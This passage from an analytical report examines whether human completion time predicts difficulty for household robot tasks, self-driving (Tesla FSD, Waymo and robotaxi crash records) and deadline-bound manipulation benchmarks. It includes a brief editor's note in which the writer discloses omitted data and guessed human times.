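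*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), by the team that came second, reports that the demonstrations last 352 seconds on average, compared with 397 in the 2025 edition, which had 50 tasks. The new edition keeps those tasks and their demonstrations and adds 50 more tasks, which must average about 306 seconds. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a median of 5.58 minutes, close to the mean of 5.86, so a few very long demonstrations do not dominate the average.

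However, these are teleoperation times. An operator who steers a robot through a task sees through its cameras and works with its grippers, and usually takes longer than someone using their own hands. Teleoperation probably slows delicate work by the largest factor, which can change the order of the tasks. Suppose that carrying a box across a room takes 20 seconds by hand and 40 seconds by teleoperation, while plugging in a cable takes three seconds by hand and 60 by teleoperation. The cable is then the shorter task by hand but the longer one by teleoperation.

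Researchers can measure this difference directly. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026), a project on making robots move at a more human tempo, recorded 80 demonstrations by teleoperation and 40 by hand for the same tasks. It divided each task into phases and calculated the ratio of human to robot tempo for each phase, because one ratio for the whole task would not show which parts the robot should speed up. With similar ratios for BEHAVIOR's tasks, researchers could convert its demonstration lengths into figures much closer to human completion times.

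Without that correction, demonstration length may well predict robot failures better than human time does. The operator works with the same clumsy gripper and poor view as the robot policy, so demonstration length already reflects some of the difficulty they cause. A strong correlation between demonstration length and failure would be useful to engineers, but it would not show that a person's own time is a good measure of difficulty.

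The 2025 results suggest that the correlation may not be strong anyway. In Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the winning team concluded that task duration did not appear to be a fundamental obstacle. Their policy almost solved some tasks and failed all ten trials on others. The tasks it never completed usually contained one step that needed very high precision, which even human operators often failed, or a sequence of actions slightly beyond the model's abilities. This resembles the case in which a single hard step accounts for most of the risk, which would produce a weak slope. However, this evidence is the team's interpretation of its own failures, not a fitted value of β.

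*ManiLadder* (2026), a newer benchmark for manipulation, points the other way. Its creators gave each task a temporal score

T = 10·log N + M

where N is the number of time steps in a demonstration and M is the number of stages in the task. Success rates fell as T rose, which the creators attribute to errors that accumulate. But success also tended to fall when a task involved sustained contact, coordination between hands or tools, strict tolerances, or objects hidden from view, and the creators stress that no single property accounts for difficulty. Because T includes the number of stages, it is not a pure measure of length, and N counts the steps of a demonstration rather than the seconds a person would need.

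The two findings are compatible if longer tasks are harder on average but one precise step can add more difficulty than several minutes of easy work. BEHAVIOR's 100 tasks are enough to check whether length predicts difficulty, because a rank correlation between demonstration length and success stronger than about −0.2 would be distinguishable from chance. Entrants can also use other information about the tasks, such as the number of skills involved. *Openpi Comet* (2025), an account of an entry in the first challenge, reports that many tasks involve five to ten distinct skills and some more than 12. A separate test, Behavior-Skill, measures 34 categories of skill from intermediate states, much as Robots' Last Exam does with its steps.

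The most useful analysis would separate the effect of task length from the effect of precision. If tasks without a very precise step still got harder as they got longer, the chain account would hold for household work, and human time could be used to rank those tasks. If length made no difference after accounting for precision, the slope would be weak no matter how accurate the human times were. The time limit complicates this comparison because a policy can fail just by being slow. Robots in the 2026 challenge have 1.5 times the average demonstration length to finish a task, down from twice the average in 2025.

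---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out METR's RLBench data because the only copy supplied is the Substack version of a page whose metr.org copy was refused, and my earlier question about whether I may use it hasn't been answered. I found no per-task success rates in the pages on BEHAVIOR, so I could not compute a rank correlation for it. I guessed the human times used in the correlations for Epoch's tasks.

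## Driving progress stated as a time horizon

Human completion time seems to be a better measure of difficulty for driving than for laundry. A person and a self-driving car take about as long to make the same trip, and companies have logged hundreds of millions of miles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, put driving on the same scale as software. It used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road.

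### METR's calculation

METR had no set of timed drives with a pass or fail for each. It had the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the person takes over or the system hands over. The figures came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines survey answers with data from two independent tracking apps. METR turned the distance into a horizon in four steps:

1. Leave out software versions with few city or highway miles.
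2. Give city and highway miles equal weight, whatever mix the owners drove.
3. Convert miles to hours, assuming 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway.
4. Multiply by ln 2, or about 0.69, which turns an average time between failures into a half-life if the failure rate is constant.

Suppose that a version of the software averages 250 miles between disengagements in the city and 1,000 miles on the highway. Over 1,000 miles of each, it would average four disengagements in the city and one on the highway, or one every 400 miles overall. Driving 200 city miles takes 6 hours 40 minutes, and driving 200 highway miles takes 3 hours 20 minutes. The car averages 10 hours between disengagements, which gives it a time horizon of about 6.9 hours.

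The equal weighting is useful because the result would otherwise depend on how much of their driving owners did on the highway. With the same software, owners who did four fifths of their driving there would record a disengagement only once every 625 miles.

The assumed speeds are more of a problem, because slower traffic makes the car look more capable even though it drives no farther without help. If city traffic actually moves at 20 mph, the same 400 miles take over 13 hours and the horizon rises to 9.2 hours. The choice of speeds affects the level of the horizon but not its growth, because METR used the same speeds for every version.

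METR found that Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months, while software horizons were doubling every four to seven months. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the analysis, reported a sixfold improvement in three years, or about 0.9 doublings a year. Both results are from 2025 and are for one company's supervised system, and neither covers self-driving progress in 2026.

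### More road or a harder task

METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If a hypothetical car averages 10 hours between disengagements, it completes 90% of one-hour drives and 45% of eight-hour drives without help. Its chance of completing eight separate one-hour drives in a row is also 45%. The eight-hour drive gives the car more chances to fail because it has more junctions and merges, but these don't get harder as the drive goes on.

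Under METR's rule against adding up repeated tasks, a long drive would count as separate turns, merges and crossings that last a few seconds each.

Long software tasks can also be treated as chains of short steps, as they are in Ord's model, but more carries over from one step to the next than in driving. A programmer's sixth hour of work depends on decisions made in the first, and an early mistake may not surface until late in the day. Once a car has cleared a junction, almost nothing carries over except its route and the charge in its battery.

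METR's usual check on whether a horizon is meaningful can't detect this problem. A system with a constant failure rate has a slope of about 0.7 on very short drives and 0.96 at its horizon, far above METR's cutoff of 0.25, even if every mile is identical. METR didn't measure the slope for driving because it had only averages, not results for individual drives.

METR defends the omission on the grounds that mean time between failures is already a valid measure of self-driving. This is a fair defence of the underlying number, since engineers can usefully track how long a machine runs between failures without a theory of difficulty. But it does little to justify calling the result a time horizon, because that conversion is meant to compare driving with software tasks, whose length is supposed to stand for difficulty. Miles between disengagements would show just as well whether Tesla's software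 is improving.

### Roads, cities and awkward moments

Where a car drives can affect its crash risk more than how long it drives. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. On the kinds of street Waymo uses, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. At equal speeds, an injury crash is more than three times as likely in an hour of driving in San Francisco as in Phoenix, though differences in how often people report crashes may explain some of the gap.

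Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and the cities rank differently than they do for human drivers. Los Angeles has the second-lowest human rate of the five cities but Waymo's highest. Five cities are too few to establish much, but there is no sign in these rates that the places where people crash most are also the hardest for Waymo's cars.

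Crash data also complicate the contrast between city and highway driving. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calls city driving much more complex, and counts 414 airbag-deployment crashes off the highway and 536 on it for Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the first nine months of 2026. Tesla's October report put 42% of FSD miles off the highway. Together, these figures give nearly equal crash rates per mile on both kinds of road. Cars cover highway miles about twice as fast, so an hour on the highway would have nearly twice as many airbag crashes as an hour in the city.

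That comparison is rough because the crash counts may include Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which suits highways better. Still, the roads where a car needs help most often may not be the ones where a failure is most dangerous. A car may need help at every other junction in town without hurting anyone, then go a thousand miles on the highway before failing at 70 mph.

Motorhead also describes five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own. A situation that leaves the car stuck may last less than a minute, so the length of the trip is a poor guide to whether the car can handle it.

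### What a disengagement leaves out

A 50% success rate means little for driving, where one failure can kill. The hypothetical car with a 6.9-hour horizon has a 99% chance of completing a six-minute drive without help, and a 99.9% chance of completing a 36-second one. The choice of 50% doesn't affect how systems rank here, but it makes the horizon sound reassuring for a car that needs rescuing on half of its seven-hour drives.

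The term "rescue" also covers very different events. A driver may take over to avoid a cyclist, to choose a better parking space, or to get moving when the car has hesitated and someone behind is honking. The average distance between disengagements gives all three the same weight.

Tesla's time horizon is far longer when measured by major collisions than by disengagements. The preliminary METR analysis, which used disengagements, put it roughly level with software's, then about an hour and a half. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports Tesla's claim that North American owners drive around 5 million miles with FSD before a major collision. At METR's average of 40 mph, that is more than ten years of non-stop driving, over 50,000 times as long as the METR horizon. Part of the difference is due to people taking over in time, and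 part to most disengagements being unlikely to end in a major collision anyway. These two figures alone aren't enough to work out how much each cause contributes.

The statistics still need attention even with a person at the wheel. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which federal filings listed one of the systems as engaged. The filings don't establish that the software caused the crashes, but an average distance between disengagements gives no warning of such crashes.

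METR acknowledges that drivers may turn the system on only in conditions they know it can handle, which would inflate the horizon. This bias may change over time. As the software improves, people try it on harder roads, and the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Equal weighting corrects for that shift, but not for owners who start using FSD in heavy rain or at a junction they used to avoid. A driver who comes to trust the car may also let it sort out a problem that would once have prompted a takeover, which would lengthen the horizon without any change in the software.

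### The data Waymo did not publish

METR's biggest concern was that it had measured Tesla, when it thought Waymo was probably far ahead. It could find no usable Waymo data. In other domains, METR drew its trendlines only through the best systems of their time. A reader of the preliminary version also argued that progress should be measured by the leading company. Its author replied that there were claims of one Waymo disengagement every 17,000 miles, but wouldn't use them without a precise definition. At 30 mph, that figure would have given a horizon of about 16 days.

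California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) cites Waymo's own figures of 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017 and 11,000 in 2018. Claims Journal (2020) gives 13,219 for 2019, just ahead of 12,221 for Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. Waymo's distance per disengagement grew by an average of 0.6 doublings a year over those two years, the same pace METR later found for Tesla, but most of the growth came in the first year.

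Robohub calls disengagements a messy statistic because different teams report different things, and Claims Journal notes that the companies questioned the statistic's value. According to Consumer Watchdog, cars from Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, went 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but only 646 in 2025. At 30 mph, Nuro's horizon fell from 47 hours to 15. The software may have got worse, but testing on harder streets or telling safety drivers to be more cautious would also lower the figure.

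The reports also leave out most of the driving that now matters. California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, says that cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, including 3.3 million by Waymo. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles across five metropolitan areas without a human driver who could disengage the system.

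### The 2026 crash record

Driverless cars have no driver to take over, so crashes are the natural failures to count. By Waymo's figures through June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower. The published differences imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

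Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but its method is careful. It excludes freeways from the human baseline, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. Other researchers can check the crash counts against federal records. The results apply to the places Waymo serves, none of which gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts have pointed to the fleet's reliance on pre-mapped roads and to the rarity of catastrophic crashes.

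An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for humans (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception, but Waymo's data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. A study that counts minor crashes can rank cities differently from one that counts injuries.

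Tesla's robotaxi record is much shorter. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It put this at four times the human rate, using Tesla's estimate that people have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as people when it used a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

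The second comparison is probably too harsh on Tesla. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual driver crashes more often than a count of crashes per mile suggests. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Fortune's 500,000 miles is close to the crash figure, but a robotaxi fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human baseline is one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles. Tesla's rate is about five times that. Even this baseline understates how often people crash, because they don't report most of their minor crashes to the police.

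Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) explains that the monitors first moved to cars following behind, and that Tesla now allows occasional remote control. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company claimed a clean record in July. Dow objects that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. Nearly all of those must have happened with a monitor aboard, since the driverless crashes in Motorhead's count begin in May. But that count also includes three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so Tesla's claim depends heavily on what it considers "notable".

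By the end of September, the driverless cars had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles), according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes over that distance, or one every 83,000 miles, and argues that the record is getting worse because monthly crashes rose to nine in August and six in September.

Tesla's mileage suggests the opposite for September. The fleet reached one million miles on about 3 September and nearly two million by the end of the month. It therefore had about 18 crashes in the first million miles and six in the next, so the distance between crashes roughly tripled. If the underlying crash rates were equal, a difference this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Late crash reports could still narrow the difference. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes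 eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, but the crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

### The horizons each record implies

The table applies METR's conversion to each record, using 30 mph for city fleets and 40 mph for FSD's mix of roads. The horizons are in non-stop driving time.

| Driver | Failure counted | Miles between failures | Horizon | Source |
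|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro test cars, 2025 | Disengagement | 646 | 15 hours | Consumer Watchdog |
| Waymo test cars, 2019 | Disengagement | 13,219 | 13 days | Claims Journal |
| Tesla driverless robotaxis, to September 2026 | Any reported crash | 83,000 | 80 days | Motorhead |
| People in Waymo's cities | Crash with any injury | 265,000 | 8 months | Waymo |
| Waymo, insurance institute study | Crash | 780,000 | 2 years | TechSpot |
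| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crash with any injury | 1.5 million | 4 years | Waymo |
| Tesla FSD with a driver, 2025 | Major collision | 5 million | 10 years | O'Kane |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 90 million | 240 years | Waymo |

Much of the spread comes from which kind of failure is counted. Waymo's horizons of four years and 240 years come from the same cars over the same 271 million miles. The 240-year horizon is very uncertain because it is based on about three crashes. Its 95% interval runs from about 80 years to more than 1,100.

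Tesla's FSD appears to have a longer horizon than Waymo's four years, but it had a person ready to intervene, drove partly on highways, and only major collisions counted as failures. Tesla's robotaxis look far worse than Waymo's cars partly because their row includes every reported crash. Such reports can include bumps that a human driver would never mention. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. The number of Tesla failures is also debatable, because a remote operator was driving in three of the 24 driverless crashes. Leaving those out would lengthen the horizon from 80 days to 91.

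Crashes also depend on other people's driving. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the count includes them regardless of who was at fault. If a robotaxi could not prevent half of its crashes, eliminating the other half would only double its horizon. A model's horizon on software tasks has no such ceiling, because no one else is editing the same files while it works.

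Even in software, METR distrusts its measurements above 16 hours. All the driving horizons of months or years are far longer than the longest trip anyone takes, and they depend entirely on assuming a constant failure rate. They are still useful as failure rates, but they don't describe a task that a person could complete and a machine could attempt.

A trip is a more natural unit. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which presents data from California's utilities regulator, gives 7.1 Waymo collisions per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, so more than 99.99% of trips ended without one. If researchers also knew the length and roads of each trip, they could test whether long trips are harder for the car or only give it more chances to crash. On similar roads, collisions per trip would rise in proportion to driving time if only exposure mattered, and faster if long trips were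 harder.

Each doubling of the horizon halves the crash rate, but each successive doubling prevents fewer crashes. Over 100 million miles, going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes prevents 200 crashes, while going from 1 million to 2 million prevents 50. Waymo recommends reporting crashes per mile for a similar reason, since equal gains in miles between crashes can mean very different reductions in crashes.

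## Run length, speed and deadlines

The driving horizons were times between failures, converted into hours. Other robotics figures in units of time are as easy to mistake for a time horizon. A company may report how long its robot ran unattended, or how long it took to do a job. Researchers also use the word "horizon" for the number of moves a policy plans ahead. Some tasks have a time limit, such as having to act before a cup falls or milk boils over. None of these is the time a person needs to finish the task, though a time limit can affect how that time relates to difficulty.

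### A day of napkins

In April 2025, Dyna Robotics announced that its model DYNA-1 could run a pair of fixed arms for more than 24 hours without human help (RoboticsTomorrow (2025)). *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce (2025)) describes the task, which was to take a cloth napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. In one 24-hour run the robot folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. An early report by Robotics and Automation News (2025) put the count at more than 700.

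At 850 napkins a day, the robot spent about 102 seconds on each napkin. A person would need about 61 seconds. Under METR's rule for repeated tasks, this counts as a one-minute task done 850 times.

Treating the whole day as one task gives strange results. If every napkin had to come out right, a robot with a 99.4% success rate would have a 0.6% chance of getting through all 850. METR's driving conversion would give roughly two hours, because the robot has an even chance of folding about 115 napkins in a row without a bad one, and a human would need about that long to fold them. The same run could appear in a chart as one minute, two hours or 24 hours, but only one minute is the length of a task the robot actually did.

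The long run is still good evidence of whether the robot gets stuck, which short tests miss. Robotics and Automation News notes that robot foundation models running for long periods often ended up in states they couldn't recover from. About five of DYNA-1's folds failed, but none of them stopped the robot. If each napkin had carried a 0.1% risk of jamming the robot, the chance of a day without a jam would have been only 43%.

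Dyna's robots now work up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise, and Epoch AI's February review says they handled over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Robots on long shifts don't always work alone, though. The review also mentions Loki Robotics' cleaning robots, which worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months but were teleoperated in many unusual situations.

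### Single tasks longer than ten minutes

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave its robots a memory for "complex tasks longer than ten minutes". *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tasks.

In one task, the robot had to fetch everything for a recipe from cupboards, drawers and the fridge, put each item in the right place, and close the doors afterwards. The team trained it on 42 recipes and tested it on five of them, in kitchens it had never seen. Most recipes were worth six or seven points, one per item. The other task was to clean a kitchen by wiping the counter, putting food away, and washing dishes with soap and running water, about eight subtasks in all. Each policy had ten attempts at each recipe and ten at cleaning the kitchen.

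The robot's memory consists of a short written summary of what it has done so far, which the model rewrites as it works, and video of the last few seconds, or up to 54 seconds in some tests. Both were necessary. Without the video, the robot could lose track of how long it had been wiping a surface and never stop. The summary helped it keep its place in the recipe and remember to close doors it had opened.

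A full log of past instructions worked much worse than the summary. People demonstrating a task usually pick up a bowl on the first try, so "pick up the bowl" usually appears only once per demonstration in the training data. A robot that needs three tries gets a log that repeats the instruction three times, unlike the logs it was trained on.

Like long software tasks, and unlike the napkin run, these are single tasks in which what the robot should do in minute ten depends on what it did in minute two. The longest took the robot up to 15 minutes, but Torne and colleagues don't give human times. If the robot was three to ten times slower than a person, as robots typically are, a person would take between one and a half and five minutes to do a 15-minute job, which seems about right for getting seven things out of kitchen cupboards.

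Short tasks can also require memory. In a much shorter test, a person hid an object in one of four drawers while the robot watched. A policy without memory could only pick a drawer by chance, and it found the object about a quarter of the time.

### The robot's own pace

How long a robot takes depends partly on how people taught it, because policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations copy their slow pace. In *EgoSpeedUp*, a policy trained in the usual way took 14.8 seconds to straighten a rope and succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts. The researchers then adjusted the training data to match the pace of people doing the task by hand. The new policy took 5.6 seconds and succeeded 16 times.

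Training a robot to move faster can make it succeed less often. When the robot had to move a small tower of blocks, training it at four times the original pace cut its time from 14.5 seconds to 4.9 but reduced its successes from 11 in 20 to 5 in 20. At the human-derived pace, it took 12.9 seconds and succeeded 17 times. The human completion time of each task was the same throughout.

A robot's computation can take far longer than its movement. *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which a language-model-based policy stretched a 5.2-second demonstration to nearly four minutes, with up to 97.8% of the time spent on the model's computation. It also cites a system that took a median of 13.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated handling tasks. Treating that median as a time horizon would credit the system with 14-minute tasks because it was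 slow.

### Moves planned ahead

Modern robot policies usually predict a batch of moves at once. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) defines the *prediction horizon* as the number of moves in the batch and the *execution horizon* as the number the robot carries out before it looks again and makes a new plan. (VLA stands for vision-language-action model, a common type of robot policy.) The *EgoSpeedUp* policy plans 16 moves ahead, which is about 1.6 seconds because its training data has ten moves per second. A robot with a horizon of a second or two can clean a kitchen for 15 minutes because it keeps making new plans.

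Longer plans don't necessarily make a robot more capable either. *GaussVLA* (2026) tested a policy on sequences of five simulated tasks. Planning 20 moves ahead instead of ten raised the average number of tasks it completed in a row from 1.47 to 1.65, but at 50 moves it did worse on every measure. In *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that long plans help with the overall course of a movement and short ones with fine control.

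Carrying out fewer moves before replanning also lets the robot react sooner, but the model must compute more often, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out. A robot that made 50 moves at 25 a second before looking again would miss anything that happened in those two seconds. That delay hardly matters when the robot is handling a napkin, but a cup can fall off a table and break in less than half a second.

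### How a deadline can reverse the relationship

Suppose a machine needs 0.4 seconds on average to see a falling cup, decide what to do and close its gripper, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. A cup takes 0.6 seconds to fall 1.8 meters, and the machine catches 98% of cups dropped from that height. It catches half the cups dropped from 0.8 meters, which fall for 0.4 seconds, and about 2% of those dropped from 0.2 meters, which fall for 0.2 seconds.

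A person must also catch the cup before it lands, and only successful catches count toward human completion time, so that time can't be longer than the fall. As the drop gets shorter, human completion time has to shrink while the task gets harder, which makes β negative. This is a true reversal because it occurs within a single kind of task.

People, like robots, drop more cups when they have less time. But a person begins to struggle when the time available falls to a few tenths of a second, while a robot controlled by a large language model may struggle at 20 seconds.

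### Action windows

*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that measures this directly. A pair of simulated robot arms must do each of 18 tasks within an *action window*, the period in which acting can still succeed. In six tasks, the robot's own action opens the window. For example, once it applies glue, it has 30 seconds to fit a handle and press it down. In another six, the robot can see that the window is approaching, as when milk heats up. In the last six, there is no reliable warning, as when a cup falls. One of these is the classic reaction test of catching a dropped ruler. Its window is 0.255 seconds, the time the ruler takes to fall about 32 cm.

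Five people did the tasks by teleoperation, seeing only the robot's head camera view. In the simplest of the AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used the camera image to choose where the arms should go next, taking about 12 seconds per decision. The table gives average scores.

| How the window opens | Average window | People, real time | GPT-6.1 Sol, real time | Computing time ÷ 10 | Computing time ÷ 100 |
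|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own action | 21.8 s | 91.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| After visible signs | 18.1 s | 97.8% | 0% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Without warning | 2.2 s | 67.2% | 0% | 11.6% | 52.3% |
| All tasks | | 85.4% | 0% | 23.3% | 46.1% |

In real time, a falling cup lands long before the model makes its first decision. Even a 20-second window leaves time for only one decision, and most of these tasks need several. All eight combinations of model and control software scored zero. Some got partway through a task, but most tasks had no partial credit.

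The last two columns give the results when Zhan and colleagues discounted the computing time. Normally, if the model spends 12 seconds on a decision, the simulation runs on for 12 seconds in the meantime. With a tenfold discount it runs on for 1.2 seconds, and with a hundredfold discount for 0.12. The discount doesn't change how fast the arms move, how fast the milk heats, how long the windows last or how well the model judges what it sees. The results are therefore a rough estimate of how the same model would do on much faster hardware.

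The discount can't be applied to people, so Zhan and colleagues slowed down the whole simulation when people were tested. This gave people more time to move as well as to think, and their scores rose to 93.3% and then 100%. Only the real-time scores allow a fair comparison between people and AI, and even these slightly favor the AI because they leave out the time between sending the model a request and the start of its reply.

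The results look like a reversal at the tenfold discount, where the model did worst on the tasks with the shortest windows, but at the hundredfold discount it did best on them. Many of those tasks require little movement once the timing is right. In the ruler test, for example, the gripper starts in position and only has to close. Six of the eight combinations still did worst on tasks without warning at the hundredfold discount. Window length is also only a stand-in for human completion time, which the benchmark doesn't report.

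Another experiment supports the idea that what matters is how long a decision takes relative to the window. Zhan and colleagues imposed a fixed delay on every decision, whatever the real computing time. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 50.3% when the delay was less than 6% of the window, 40.8% when it was 6 to 20%, and 10.8% when it was longer. Compared this way, the tasks without warning were no longer consistently the hardest. With the longest delays, the model scored 25.5% on them and zero on the tasks in which its own action opened the window.

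Faster computation wouldn't solve everything, since the model still failed more than half the time when computing was nearly instant. In one conveyor task, it computed for 3.2 fewer seconds but took 4.4 seconds longer on extra looks and arm movements before closing the gripper. Telling it when a window had opened and how much time remained raised its score by 7.9 percentage points when decisions were quick, but by only 1.4 when they were slow.

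### RoboClock

RoboClock, also from November 2026, distinguishes between robots that can't do a task and robots that do it too late. Its 60 simulated tasks are of three kinds: acting within a certain period, such as closing a tap when the right amount of water has flowed out; reacting to a surprise, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning; and keeping up a steady rate, such as supplying a ball every 12 seconds. Zhao and colleagues tested more than 30 systems at the easiest level, and the table shows four of them.

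| System | Did the task, however late | On time, with the simulation paused for thinking | On time, with thinking time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenWAM-α, trained on 45 of the tasks | 14.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Human teleoperators completed every task and were on time in 96% of attempts. The AI systems' most common problem was being unable to do a task at any speed, and GPT-6 Astra couldn't do 77% of the tasks even with unlimited time. It did some tasks on time when the simulation paused while it thought, but it missed the deadline on about five sixths of those once its thinking time counted. The equivalent share for Gemini was just over half, lower mainly because Gemini needed fewer rounds of thinking.

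Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy computes its moves so quickly that counting its thinking time makes very little difference. But it is a specialist, and it failed every attempt at the 15 tasks it hadn't trained on. No system in the table completed any steady-rate task when its thinking time was counted.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated GPT-6 Astra at different speeds. As its output rose from 35 to 3,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, its on-time success rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, with little gain beyond 1,000 tokens per second. Faster hardware could therefore raise on-time success even if the model got no better at handling objects.

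A robot can also act too early or too late for reasons unrelated to its speed. In one task, π0.5 had learned to lift something out of a liquid after 12 seconds. When the instruction changed to 15 seconds, it still lifted after 12 and failed all ten attempts. It had apparently learned when the lift happened in its training examples rather than how to wait for a stated time.

### When slowness should count as failure

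METR can mostly ignore speed on software tasks because AI agents usually finish them sooner than people do. With robots, the time limit can decide the result. DYNA-1 took about 1.7 times as long as a person to fold each napkin, so it would pass nearly every fold if the limit were twice the human time and fail nearly every one if the limit were equal to it.

Epoch AI argues that speed matters less at home than it seems. A robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work, and one that runs while the owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. This argument is convincing for laundry because the clothes don't get worse while the robot works.

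The review similarly argues that, for businesses, a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for being slow. This holds only if the robot takes at most 2.5 times as long as a person, because otherwise it can't match an eight-hour shift in 20 hours. Typical robots are slower than that. DYNA-1, running for 24 hours at 60% of human speed, does more than 14 hours of human work. A robot that does less than a full shift's work would have to be cheap enough to make up the difference.

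Speed matters more on a conveyor. In an hour-long demonstration, Figure's humanoid handled packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but took about four times as long per package as an average worker. On a belt running at the worker's pace, it would miss about three of every four packages. Four such robots could share the belt if each package stayed within reach for long enough. Adding slow robots would not help with catching a falling cup, because each would be too late.

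So slowness should count as failure when the delay spoils the result, and the time limit should be based on whatever imposes the deadline, such as the belt, the cup or the milk, rather than on a multiple of human time. For other tasks, it makes more sense to report speed alongside the success rate. Some tasks need both approaches. In Physical Intelligence's grilled cheese test, the robot had to cook each side for between 30 seconds and three minutes, but its score didn't depend on how long it took to assemble the sandwich.

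## One scale for software, driving and manipulation

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra writes software and also controls robots, but a single time horizon covering both would hide how much success rates can differ between them. A hypothetical system might have a horizon of eight hours in software and one minute in manipulation, with a slope of 0.6 in each. It would complete four-minute tasks 98% of the time in software and 23% of the time in manipulation.

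If testers fit one curve to both domains, its shape depends on which tasks they choose. Robot tests tend to be short and software tests long, so testers might use manipulation tasks of one, two and four minutes and software tasks of 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The best curve through those six has a slope, β, of −0.36, so longer tasks appear easier even though they are harder within each domain. With tasks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes in each domain, β has the right sign but is only 0.22, and the horizon is 23 minutes.

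| Human completion time | Software | Manipulation | Pooled curve, short robot tasks and long software tasks | Pooled curve, same lengths in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 50% | 32% | 73% |
| 4 minutes | 98% | 23% | 50% | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 5% | 74% | 48% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 2% | 86% | 37% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.5% | 92% | 28% |

The 23-minute horizon in the last column doesn't describe the system's ability in either domain, because at that length the system completes 93% of software tasks and 6% of manipulation tasks. The pooled slope would also fail METR's cutoff of 0.25, which either domain would pass easily by itself. And the testers could lengthen the horizon just by adding software tasks.

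Mixing unlike tasks can also make an agent's risk of failure seem to fall during a task. Zhao notes that demographers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

### METR's nine benchmarks

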